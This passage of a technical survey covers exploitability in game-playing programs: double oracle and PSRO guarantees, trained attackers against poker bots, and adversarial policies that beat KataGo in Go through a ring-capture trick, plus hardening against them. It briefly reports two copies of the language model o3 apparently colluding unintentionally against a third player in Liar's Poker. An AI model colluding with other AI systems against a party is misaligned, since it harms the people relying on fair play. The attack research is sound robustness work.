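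$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \underbrace{\frac12\sum_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i' \in \Pi_i} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big]}_{\text{within the population}} + \underbrace{\frac12\sum_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \max_{\pi_i' \in \Pi_i} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})\Big]}_{\text{discovery gap}}.$$

Wang and colleagues state this identity for the sum over the players, without the factors of one half. The payoff matrix gives the first part directly. The discovery gap contains a maximum over all strategies the rules allow, so measuring it requires a best-response search of the full game.

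Here is the split for several mixtures of rock, paper and scissors in the five-strategy game, with both players using the same mixture:

| Mixture | Within the population | Discovery gap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half rock, half paper | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A third of each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

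Strong earns 0.5 against every mixture from the second row to the last, so the true exploitability stays the same while exploitability within the population falls from 0.5 to 0. That fall could be mistaken for steady progress towards an equilibrium. A discovery gap of 0 also doesn't mean that the population is complete. Always playing rock has no gap because paper, which is in the population, already exploits it more than Strong does.

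Wang and colleagues needed the identity to state what their own algorithm, Virtual Double Oracle, guarantees. After every round of learning, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each strategy in the population by a factor that grows with the strategy's payoff in that round, instead of solving each restricted game from scratch. When a new strategy joins, Virtual Double Oracle gives it the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start, whereas an earlier method, Online Double Oracle, resets all the weights to be equal. This reconstructed weight is easy to compute, because a strategy's total payoff over $\tau$ rounds is $\tau$ times its payoff against the opponent's average play. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new strategy's reconstructed weight is 3, the new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each strategy 1/3.

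After $T$ rounds of learning with at most $k$ strategies per player, exploitability within the population is at most of order $\sqrt{k/T}$, compared with $\sqrt{k \ln k / T}$ for Online Double Oracle. The proof requires that new strategies don't get too much of the weight when they are added. Wang and colleagues support this condition with measurements but don't prove that it always holds. Even when it does, the bound covers only the part of exploitability that comes from strategies within the population.

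The experiments therefore separately measure the full-game exploitability of the restricted equilibrium. No strategy in the population can exploit this equilibrium, so any exploitability is entirely discovery gap. In Kuhn poker, it reached roughly 0 after about 20 best-response searches with Virtual Double Oracle and about 55 with equal resets. The weights affect which opponents the search responds to, and so which strategies it finds. The reduction in searches is purely an experimental result.

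### Why internal results cannot bound the gap

The gap cannot be estimated from the payoff matrix, even if new members have stopped changing it much. Take any population with any payoff matrix, and suppose first that the game allows no other strategies, so the restricted equilibrium has an exploitability of 0. Now add to the game one strategy, X, that scores $c > 0$ against every member. X isn't in the population, so the payoff matrix stays the same. But every mixture of members now loses $c$ to X, so the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium becomes $c$.

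Any calculation that uses only the internal payoffs, such as a rating, a Nash cluster, a diversity score or an estimate of exploitability, must give the same answer for both games. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, $c$ can be anything up to 1, so no such calculation can give a bound better than the trivial one. Playing more internal games only makes the entries of the matrix more accurate. In the five-strategy game, Strong corresponds to X, and $c = 0.5$.

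Much the same argument works if we change the programs instead of the rules, which avoids the fair objection that the rules of chess or poker are known. Suppose that no member of a chess population ever opens with a certain pawn move, and that we alter every member to resign as soon as an opponent does. Games between members stay exactly the same, but an outsider can now win every game as White by opening with that move. Here, even a complete record of the members' games would not reveal the weakness.

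Neither construction implies that real populations have weaknesses like these. Trained programs usually generalize to some extent, and one that plays well in a million positions will probably play sensibly in many others. But this is an assumption about the program and its opponents, and the internal results can't establish it.

### Assuming that outsiders are similar

A different elementary argument gives a bound if an outsider plays much like the population. For a fixed program mixture $\sigma_1$, playing against the outsider gives one distribution over complete games, and playing against some mixture from the opponent's hull gives another. The total variation distance $d$ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no game could occur under both.

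To turn one distribution into the other, one has to move a share $d$ of the probability from some games to others. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, each unit of probability that moves can change the average by at most 2. The outsider therefore costs the program at most $2d$ compared with the mixture, and

$$u_1(\sigma_1, \text{outsider}) \;\ge\; v_\Pi - 2d.$$

Suppose the program plays the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, and an opponent plays rock 90% of the time and Strong 10% of the time. The nearest mixture in the hull is to play rock every time, which is at a distance of 0.1. The program can therefore lose at most 0.2 on average, and it actually loses 0.05.

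The bound weakens quickly in long games. If an outsider's choices differ from the mixture's by at most 1% at each move, the chance that they differ at least once in 100 moves can reach $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The bound then allows a loss of 1.27, which is more than the loss from losing every game. Keeping the possible loss below 0.2 requires a difference of at most about 0.1% per move.

The assumption is hardest to defend for opponents who are trying to find a weakness, because they have an incentive to play differently from the population. It is more plausible for ordinary players, and one can test the program directly on a sample of their games.

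### How large a population has to be

Czarnecki and colleagues prove a different guarantee, that a large enough population keeps improving. They start from an idealized game of skill whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all cycles lie within layers. From top to bottom, the layers get wider and then narrower.

In each round of training, a search finds a strategy that beats every member of a fixed-size population, and that strategy replaces one of them. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the layer of its strongest member. If all the members are below the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as the widest layer.

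A strategy that beats every member of the population can't come from a layer below the strongest member's. It can come from the same layer only if it beats all the members already there. Once the population contains that whole layer, a strategy that beats every member must come from a higher one, because a strategy in the same layer would have to beat itself.

The proof needs a rule for which member to drop, but the theorem doesn't specify one. In the five-strategy game with a second weak strategy added, the population could be rock and the two weak strategies. If paper then replaces rock, scissors replaces paper and rock replaces scissors, training cycles forever, even though the population has as many members as the layer has strategies. Dropping the oldest member, as the experiments do, avoids this. With that rule, two members would be enough here, because none of rock, paper and scissors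 beats both of the others.

Real games don't have such neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also prove a version for Nash clusters. If the population contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of that cluster belongs to a higher one. This is because a cluster's best mixture at least ties with every strategy in the clusters below it, so each of those strategies fails to beat at least one member. A strategy from the same cluster can't beat every member either, because it would have to beat itself.

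A strategy in a higher cluster can be easier to exploit than one in a lower cluster. Consider a game with rock, paper, scissors and a fourth strategy, Safe, that loses to each of the other three by 0.1. The first three form the top cluster, and Safe alone forms the lower one. A population of only Safe therefore contains a whole cluster, and its exploitability is 0.1. Rock beats Safe and belongs to the higher cluster, as the theorem implies, but always playing rock has an exploitability of 1.

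Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of population size using the payoff matrices they had built from samples of agents. They started with the weakest agents in the sample and, in each round, replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average, a looser condition than beating every member. They chose the weakest to compensate for the sample having too many strong agents. Small populations cycled. Larger ones got stronger before they also got stuck in a cycle, and above a critical size training reached the best agents in almost all the experiments. No population size was enough in the disc game, and a population of one was enough in a pure Elo game.

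This supports the idea that larger populations help to escape cycles. But the best agents here are the best of a sample of about a thousand strategies, and training could not include any strategy from outside that sample. The critical population sizes apply to these samples and this deliberately pessimistic search, so they are not estimates of the size needed for full tic-tac-toe, let alone StarCraft II.

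Czarnecki and colleagues note that there is no simple way to find the required size in advance. Measuring the widest layer means going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. Their theorem on long cycles implies that Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. All the strategies in a cycle must be in the same layer, because otherwise a lower strategy would have to beat a higher one. Go's widest layer therefore has at least $2^{1000}$ members, and a population that starts below it can never be large enough.

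Czarnecki and colleagues think the theorem explains why modest populations can work when training starts from strong players, such as programs that imitate people. The explanation depends on the layers near the top being small. But the Go attacker mentioned earlier forms a cycle with the top program and the amateurs, so all three would have to share a layer stretching from amateur play to the best programs.

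### Convergence and its cost

Double oracle adds strategies to the population until the discovery gap closes, so the population size doesn't have to be chosen in advance. In a finite game with exact best responses, it always ends at an equilibrium of the full game. Zhang and colleagues prove that Global PSRO has the same guarantee, also with exact best responses.

The restricted equilibrium can become more exploitable from one round to the next. In their work on Anytime PSRO, McAleer and colleagues constructed a family of games in which this happens in every round except the last. Their alternative, anytime double oracle, uses each player's least exploitable mixture instead. Its exploitability is therefore the population exploitability, which never rises. The algorithm needs at most as many rounds as the game has deterministic strategies.

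This mixture also guarantees player 1 a minimum expected payoff against every strategy outside the population. If player 1's least exploitable mixture earns −0.1 against a best response to it, no opponent can push player 1 below −0.1. This guarantee is much stronger than the restricted equilibrium's, but computing it requires solving a game in which the opponent can use every strategy the rules allow. For larger games, McAleer and colleagues alternate between updating the mixture and computing a best response to it. If they continue until the error is at most $\epsilon$, exploitability can't rise by more than $2\epsilon$ from one round to the next. Anytime PSRO replaces the best response with a policy that is still learning, so this bound no longer holds, although exploitability seldom rose in their experiments.

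The game of naming the bigger number is one of five in which Zhang and Sandholm prove that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds. The algorithm doesn't specify where to start, or which equilibrium or best response to use when there are several. The table shows what each result assumes about these choices. "Worst" means the choice that makes the algorithm run longest, and a game has tree form if each position can arise in only one way.

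| Game | Start | Restricted equilibria | Best responses | Strategies needed for an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, fully visible | Any | Any | Any | Exponentially many |
| Zero-sum, partly hidden | Random | Any | Any | 1 |
| Zero-sum, fully visible | Random | Any | Worst | 1 |
| Not zero-sum, partly hidden, tree form | Worst | Worst | Any | 1 |
| Zero-sum, fully visible, tree form | Worst | Worst | Worst | 2 |

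In the first row, one player writes down a string of $k$ bits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium has to include exponentially many strings, so any method that adds strings one at a time will be slow. An approximate equilibrium is much easier to reach, since after $2t$ rounds no player can gain more than about $1/t$. In the second row, the bigger-number game, the restricted equilibria and best responses are all unique, so no tie-breaking rule would speed up double oracle.

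The results are weaker for tree-form games, the form in which researchers usually write poker. In the game behind the last row, chance picks one of $k$ situations, and each player then chooses 0 or 1. If $k$ is 20, one player can still gain 0.1 by switching strategies until at least round 524,288, so exploitability stays at 0.05 or more until then. But this happens only if the other player keeps adding best responses that gain nothing over the current mixture. Zhang and Sandholm point out that the result no longer holds if the algorithm adds a strategy only when it improves the payoff by some minimum amount. They leave open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow in tree-form games without worst-case choices.

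### Inexact best responses

The argument that double oracle stops at an equilibrium assumes exact best responses. If the search can fall short of the best response by up to $\epsilon_1$, a player may still be able to gain up to $\epsilon_1$ by deviating when the algorithm stops. McAleer and colleagues prove a bound for XDO that also covers error in solving the restricted game. If that solution is accurate to within $\epsilon_2$, neither player can gain more than $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ by deviating in the full game.

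That would be useful if one knew $\epsilon_1$, but reinforcement learning doesn't provide this error, because one would have to know the best response already to calculate it. For example, if a search misses Strong as the response to the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, its error is 0.5, which equals the exploitability it was supposed to measure.

Inexact responses can also change which algorithm works best. Wang and colleagues degraded exact best responses in two ways. In one test, each action in the response had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. In the other, they computed an exact best response to a sample of 10 of the opponent's strategies instead of the full mixture. In both tests, Virtual Double Oracle's average play was more exploitable than the equal-reset version's in Leduc poker and four-card Goofspiel. They suggest that Virtual Double Oracle puts too much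 weight on early, noisy responses. A version that discounts the past did better than both, but they chose the discount for each game after seeing the results.

### More than two players

All of these guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games. With three players, even the guarantee inside the hull fails. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choose the same side, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the odd one out loses 2 and the others gain 1 each. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 2. But if you play heads and the other two play tails, you lose 2, even though you are following an equilibrium and both opponents are using strategies from the population.

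The equilibrium protects you against one opponent changing strategy alone, but here two change together and share what you lose. This can happen without planning. Everyone playing tails is also an equilibrium, so two players from a training run that settled on tails would both play tails against a newcomer from a run that settled on heads. Randomizing helps only partly, because if you choose heads or tails with equal probability, you still lose an average of 1 to two opponents who always agree with each other. No other strategy guarantees you a smaller average loss.

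The double oracle loop can still end at an equilibrium in such games if its best responses are exact. But this only guarantees that no player gains by switching strategies while the others keep the ones the loop found for them.

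## Estimating exploitability with trained attackers

Measuring the discovery gap requires a best response in the full game, or something close to it. Such a response is easier to find than an equilibrium. If the program under test never changes, it becomes part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards, and its opponent faces an ordinary single-player problem with a definite best score and no cycling between strategies.

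### Exact best responses

In a small game, one can solve this problem by working backwards from the end. At each decision, the responder weights every hidden situation it could be in, such as each hand the opponent might hold, by how likely chance and the opponent's choices were to lead there. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average payoff. The work grows with the size of the game. Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, has about $10^{14}$ decision points. Going through them once at a billion per second takes 28 hours. No-limit hold'em, with $10^{160}$ decision points, would take $10^{151}$ seconds.

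Johanson and others made the calculation practical for limit hold'em in 2011. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) credit it with much of the later progress in that game. By 2015 a program called Cepheus had essentially solved limit hold'em, using over 900 CPU-years.

Most research on training methods has relied on much smaller games. Leduc poker has 936 information states, meaning situations that look different to the player to move. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, surveyed earlier papers and found that they computed exact exploitability only for games with at most 24,576 information states. They released software that does so for five games with 6 to 27 million. These are a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three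 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The software computes a best response in 11 to 47 seconds, while OpenSpiel, the standard library, ran out of memory on all five games with 256 GB available.

Later papers have started to use games of this size. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that three-by-three was the largest board on which exact evaluation of one of the hidden Hex games was practical. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses the new software for hidden tic-tac-toe. It first queries the trained network in every information state, then computes the exploitability of the resulting table of probabilities. This takes millions of queries, which is practical for a network but could be very slow for a program that searches before each move.

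The training methods also performed differently in the larger games. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs. PSRO did poorly in three of the five games and was erratic in a fourth. The best results came from fairly generic policy gradient methods, a form of self-play that makes a program more likely to repeat actions that worked while rewarding some randomness. They tested only the original PSRO and stopped every run after 10 million steps, so a later variant or a longer run might do better. But they also argue that small games test a different skill. Leduc poker requires very precise probabilities in a few recurring situations, while a large game requires sensible play in situations the program has never seen. Much of the evidence for diversity bonuses comes from Leduc poker, so it may not carry over to larger games.

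In one of the hidden Hex games, a single opponent is enough to prove that a strategy can't be beaten. Rudolph and colleagues found a strategy for the first player that wins with probability exactly 1 against a player who chooses legal moves at random. The random player makes every possible sequence of moves with positive probability, so if any opponent could beat the strategy, the random player would sometimes beat it too. This proof works only because the win is certain and they calculated its probability exactly. A program that wins 99.9% of its games against a random player could still lose every game to an opponent who knows the right moves.

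### Local best response in poker

No-limit hold'em is far too large for exact calculation, so until 2016 researchers judged programs for it by tournaments. Lisý and Bowling proposed a cheap attacker instead, called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy, and plays as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the opponent, multiply the probability of each pair by how often the opponent would take that action with it, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
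3. Before acting, calculate the chance of winning a showdown against this distribution by dealing out all possible remaining cards.
4. Estimate the value of calling and of each possible bet, assuming that after this action nobody bets again. Choose the highest value, or fold if none is above zero.

Write $P$ for the chips in the pot, $c$ for the amount needed to call, and $w$ for the chance of winning. Calling is worth $wP - (1-w)c$. A raise of $a$ chips is worth

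$$fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big],$$

where $f$ is the chance that the opponent folds and $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and the attacker wins half the time. Checking is worth 5. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 60% of the time, and the attacker wins 30% of the remaining showdowns, the bet is worth $6 + 0.4 \times (6 - 7) = 5.6$. So the attacker bets.

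The attacker looks only one action ahead and makes a crude assumption about later betting. But it follows the rules and never sees the opponent's cards, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response.

Four of the five programs that Lisý and Bowling tested came from an annual computer poker competition. These four used card abstraction, meaning they grouped similar hands and played every hand in a group the same way. The table shows the attacker's winnings per hand in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), with 95% margins of error of at most 0.16. Where the attacker used only the last two of the four betting rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

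| Attacker's options | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Also bet the pot or all chips | Last two | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bets | All | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bets | Last two | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

All four programs with card abstraction lost more than 3 big blinds a hand to the best of these attacks, while folding every hand would lose only 0.75. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had just come second and third in the 2016 competition, where less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separated the top three. Slumbot beat Act1 in their match but lost more to the attacker.

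Local best response sometimes won less when it had more options. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 1.05 when it could only fold or call, and 0.62 when it could choose from 56 bets in every round. This happens because it bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, even when waiting for more cards would win more. A true best response can't do worse with more options, because it can ignore them.

The last column shows a much worse failure. This program was not a competition entry, and it played a smaller game, in which each player starts with 100 big blinds instead of 200. It didn't group hands together, but it had trained only with the options to fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything. In the game restricted to those actions, an exact best response wins 0.09 a hand. Local best response lost 0.54 a hand with the same actions, which could make the program look almost unbeatable, but won 2.40 a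 hand with other bet sizes. The exact figure of 0.09 was also misleading, because it covered only opponents who use the program's own bet sizes.

### A learned best response

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced these with learning, so the same method works in other two-player zero-sum games. Their attacker plays many games against the fixed program. Before each move, it samples hidden cards from their exact probabilities given the program's past actions, and searches ahead from each sample. A neural network guides the search by suggesting moves and predicting results. The network learns from the moves the search chose and the results of the games, much as AlphaZero learns from self-play.

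In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where the true exploitability could be computed, the attacker with a neural network found between 86% and 97% of it. Another test, in Texas hold'em, compared the attacker with local best response against three simple strategies whose true exploitability was known. Those values are sums over the two players, in big blinds per game.

| Opponent | True value | Share found by learned attacker | Share found by local best response |
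|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The paper's text calls the game no-limit hold'em, but the table's caption calls it limit. The 2.33 figure suggests that it was limit, because in the no-limit game that Lisý and Bowling used, an opponent who always calls loses about 50 big blinds a hand to a best response.

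Neither attacker is better in general. Local best response does well against an opponent who always calls, because its crude assumption is true of that opponent. But it can't plan several actions ahead, which is necessary to beat a random player by as much as possible. It makes sense to run both attackers and keep the higher result, which is still a lower bound on exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues then attacked their own versions of AlphaZero. In chess, the attacker beat a copy of the program from early in training (50,000 steps), but not copies with 100,000 steps or more. They think the attacker had nothing to learn from against the later copies because it never won a game at the start. But the program could beat the chess engine Stockfish only up to level 5, so the attack failed against a program that full-strength Stockfish would very probably have beaten.

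In Go, the attack succeeded however long AlphaZero searched before each move, though the attacker needed more training against longer searches. The attacker steered the game to a nearly full board, where both sides passed and the computer's scoring rules gave the attacker the win. Human players would have removed the stones that could not survive before scoring, and AlphaZero would have won. The weakness was therefore real only under the rules the programs were playing by. Researchers later beat KataGo, a stronger Go program, with an attack that also wins under human scoring.

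### What a failed attack proves

Write $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(\pi)$ for the exploitability measured with one attacker for each side, and $\epsilon_i \ge 0$ for how far attacker $i$ falls short of a true best response. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \hat{\mathcal{E}}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2).$$

A successful attack proves that exploitability is at least $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$, apart from sampling noise, however badly the attacker was trained. If an attack gains nothing, exploitability is half the sum of the attackers' errors, which could be as large as the payoffs allow. A failed attack therefore gives an upper limit on exploitability only if there is a known upper limit on those errors. Neither Lisý and Bowling nor Timbers and colleagues provide one for games too large for exact calculation.

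An attacker that considers too few strategies can also rank two programs in the wrong order. Suppose an attacker in the five-strategy game considers only rock, paper and scissors. It gains nothing against the even mixture of the three and 0.4 against a program that plays rock 60% of the time and Strong 40% of the time, so the even mixture looks safer. But the even mixture's true exploitability is 0.5, because Strong beats it, while the other program's is 0.4.

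A failed attack can be evidence that a program has no serious weakness. Suppose the program has a 50% chance of having one, and the attacker would find it 80% of the time. A failed attack then lowers that chance to about 17%. The 80% is hard to estimate, because beating players who always fold is little evidence that the attacker can beat a strong program whose only weakness is obscure.

### Budget, access, restarts and noise

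An attacker's result depends on how much training it gets. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses exact exploitability in four games and trained attackers in three larger ones: Liar's Dice with five dice each, Battleship and no-limit hold'em. Every attacker gets 10,000 training updates, while the programs under test get about 250,000. Equal attack budgets stop researchers from attacking a rival's program harder than their own. But a program can also score well because 10,000 updates are too few to learn how to beat it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the tightness of the bound depends on the attacker's training, but they are somewhat reassured that matches between the programs gave broadly the same ranking. Match results and exploitability don't always give the same ranking, as Slumbot and Act1 show.

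Attackers also differ in how much access to the program they need. Local best response requires knowing how the program would play every hand it could hold, and the learned attacker of Timbers and colleagues uses the program's probabilities in its search. This access is legitimate because exploitability is defined by an opponent who knows the strategy. If an attacker could see the program's hidden cards, however, its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues avoid this by searching from sampled cards instead of the real ones. Yu and colleagues' attackers learn just by playing, which requires less access but also gives them less information.

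Training several attackers from different starting points and keeping the best can only improve the bound. Martin and Sandholm (2023) use this idea in *ApproxED*, a method for finding equilibria in games with continuous choices. They keep several candidate best responses to the current strategies and use whichever does best at each step. When they trained only the leading candidate, the others could stop improving, so they train all of them, with more weight on the better ones.

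They also note that a small change in a strategy can completely change the best response. If a player chooses rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best response is paper. If scissors gets the extra percentage point instead, the best response is rock. An attacker trained against last week's version of a program may therefore fail against this week's version, even if the new version is just as exploitable.

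Keeping the best of many noisy results introduces a bias in the other direction. Suppose an attacker's true win rate is 50%, and researchers evaluate it 50 times during training, with 1,000 games each time. On average, the best of those evaluations will show a win rate of about 53.6%, which is too high to report as a lower bound. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the attacker first and then measuring it again with new games. When tuning algorithms, Rudolph and colleagues similarly choose the best settings in one set of training runs and report results from another.

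### The cost of finding an exploit

Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how hard an exploit is to find, for instance by how much training the attacker needed. This would distinguish a strong chess program with one obscure losing line from one that always resigns. In their Go experiments, exploits were harder to find against the program that searched longer.

The amount of training needed to beat a program depends on the attacker, however. The chess attack shows that a method can fail completely against a program that other opponents could beat. A need for extensive training also protects a program only until one attacker succeeds, because anyone who gets a copy of that attacker can use it without further training. The amount of training is therefore a better guide to how soon someone will find a weakness than to how much damage it will do afterwards.

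The attacks can require a lot of computation. Timbers and colleagues used 68 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, for a day to attack AlphaZero. In Leduc poker, their attacker needed 150 seconds, while computing an exact best response took 30 microseconds. They recommend exact calculation wherever feasible.

### Liar's Poker with three players

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly to play a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Each player holds three digits, each a 1, 2 or 3, and players take turns bidding on how often one digit appears across all hands. A player can challenge the last bid instead of raising it. If everyone challenges, the bidder can raise their own bid once. The final bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays each of them 1 if it wasn't.

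To estimate exploitability with three players, Dewey and colleagues trained an attacker for each seat, with two fixed copies of Solly in the other seats. Each attacker trained for a million steps. Against an early version of Solly, the attackers won about 1 unit a round, out of a possible 2. Against later versions, they won about 0.25 in every seat. A network with layers four times as large did no better, which suggests that network size wasn't the limit. A different learning method or longer training might still have found more, and Dewey and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

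They also had Solly play experienced people, several of them former Wall Street traders from the 1980s. In 100 three-player hands against two people at a time, Solly won 0.17 units a hand (standard error 0.15). In two-player games, it lost 0.04 units a hand to people over 100 hands (standard error 0.10) and 0.12 units a hand to a trained attacker over 1,000 hands (standard error 0.03). Solly therefore had a weakness even though it played about evenly with very good players. Each person played it only briefly, so it is unclear whether they would have found the weakness with more practice.

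*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that exploitability is traditionally defined only for two-player zero-sum games. In the three-player game, the attackers measure how much one player can gain against two fixed copies of Solly. Even if the true value were zero, Solly could still lose to two opponents that are not copies of it.

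In a smaller experiment, Dewey and colleagues had Solly play two copies of o3, a language model from OpenAI. Per 100 rounds, one copy won 15 units, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers suggest that the copies colluded unintentionally. Both bid according to the digits they held and assumed that others did the same, so one copy's bids revealed its digits to the other. Solly's loss was small, and the researchers describe the test as preliminary.

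### Legends of Code and Magic

Match results and attack results differ most clearly in a study of Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for programming competitions. ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, chooses its moves with a neural network and doesn't search ahead. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built an opponent that searches ahead. It samples possible cards for the other player and picks the whole-turn plan with the best average result.

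This kind of search can go wrong in theory because it evaluates each sample as if the hidden cards were known, so Rubin tested whether the search made his program easier to exploit. He repeated an attack that Haluška and Schmid published against ByteRL in 2024, and used the same method against two versions of his own program. Each attacker trained for 250 rounds against a fixed defender, on 32 fixed decks. The table gives win rates in percent, and the attacker's average is over its last five evaluations.

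| Defender | Defender's wins against ByteRL | Attacker's average | Attacker's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50 | 90.1 | 97.0 |
| Search with 16 samples | 50.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
| Search with 64 samples | 56.6 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

ByteRL and the first search program are almost evenly matched, but the attacker's win rates against them differ by 28 percentage points. A tournament between the two would not have revealed this difference.

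The result for ByteRL is solid. It agrees with the 90.4% in the original study, and because it is a lower bound, it holds however good the attacker is. The claim that search made the program less exploitable is weaker, because it depends on the attacker being about equally good against all three defenders. Rubin trained only one attacker per defender, so an unlucky run could account for part of the gap. Programs that search may also simply be harder to learn against, and a longer or different attack might do much better.

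The match and attack columns also cover slightly different versions of the programs. In the matches, both search programs used 64 samples and had to guess the opponent's deck. Under attack, they knew which cards the deck contained, which should have made them stronger. Rubin also tested a version under competition time limits, and it beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games. That version never faced a trained attacker, but he expects it to be more exploitable than the two that did.

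## Go programs hardened against known attackers

Most of the programs described so far faced a trained attacker only after their own training had ended. In Go, researchers found an attack, trained the program to withstand it, attacked the new version, and repeated this several times. This process is the most direct test so far of whether a program that has learned to beat one set of opponents is also safe against the next.

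### The attack on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when this research began. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play and chooses moves using a search guided by a neural network. Visits, which measure the amount of search, are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It started from random play and would have lost every game to a strong version of KataGo, so they began with early, weak versions. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

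The researchers' first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring rules, much like the attack on AlphaZero. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. The researchers closed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. Training again against the patched program produced a very different attacker, which doesn't depend on how the computer counts the score.

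In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside first, which an amateur would find easy. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

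This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat any human in normal play. With 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. More search does help in individual positions. In ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it chose a winning move in eight with 500,000. In five positions from games against the final version, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

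People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the attack against several more top programs.

### Amateur, attacker and top program

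The attacker plays ordinary Go badly. A novice on the team beat it in both of the games they published, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It was also open to all players on the same server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and was ranked at around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. A complete beginner might well lose to it, but an experienced amateur should win easily. Its search was handicapped in these games because it predicted people's moves with KataGo's network, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped it much.

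The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Suppose an amateur always beats the attacker and always loses to KataGo. Given the attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo in the match, the equilibrium mix is 34% KataGo, 34% attacker and 32% amateur. All three belong to the same Nash cluster, even though two of them are very weak at Go by KataGo's standards.

If the spinning top hypothesis means that a strong enough program beats everything far below it, this is a serious problem for the hypothesis. A narrower version, that cycles are rare among players who have all become strong by beating ordinary opponents, survives because the attacker isn't such a player. One could also reply that KataGo isn't at the top yet, and that a better program would beat both the attacker and the amateur. KataGo's developer soon produced a program that beat both. The hypothesis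 would then be safe unless someone could find an attacker for that program too.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as players online found more variations. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the hardened networks for 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip). The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

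*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), continued the contest with KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Against the December network they trained two attackers:

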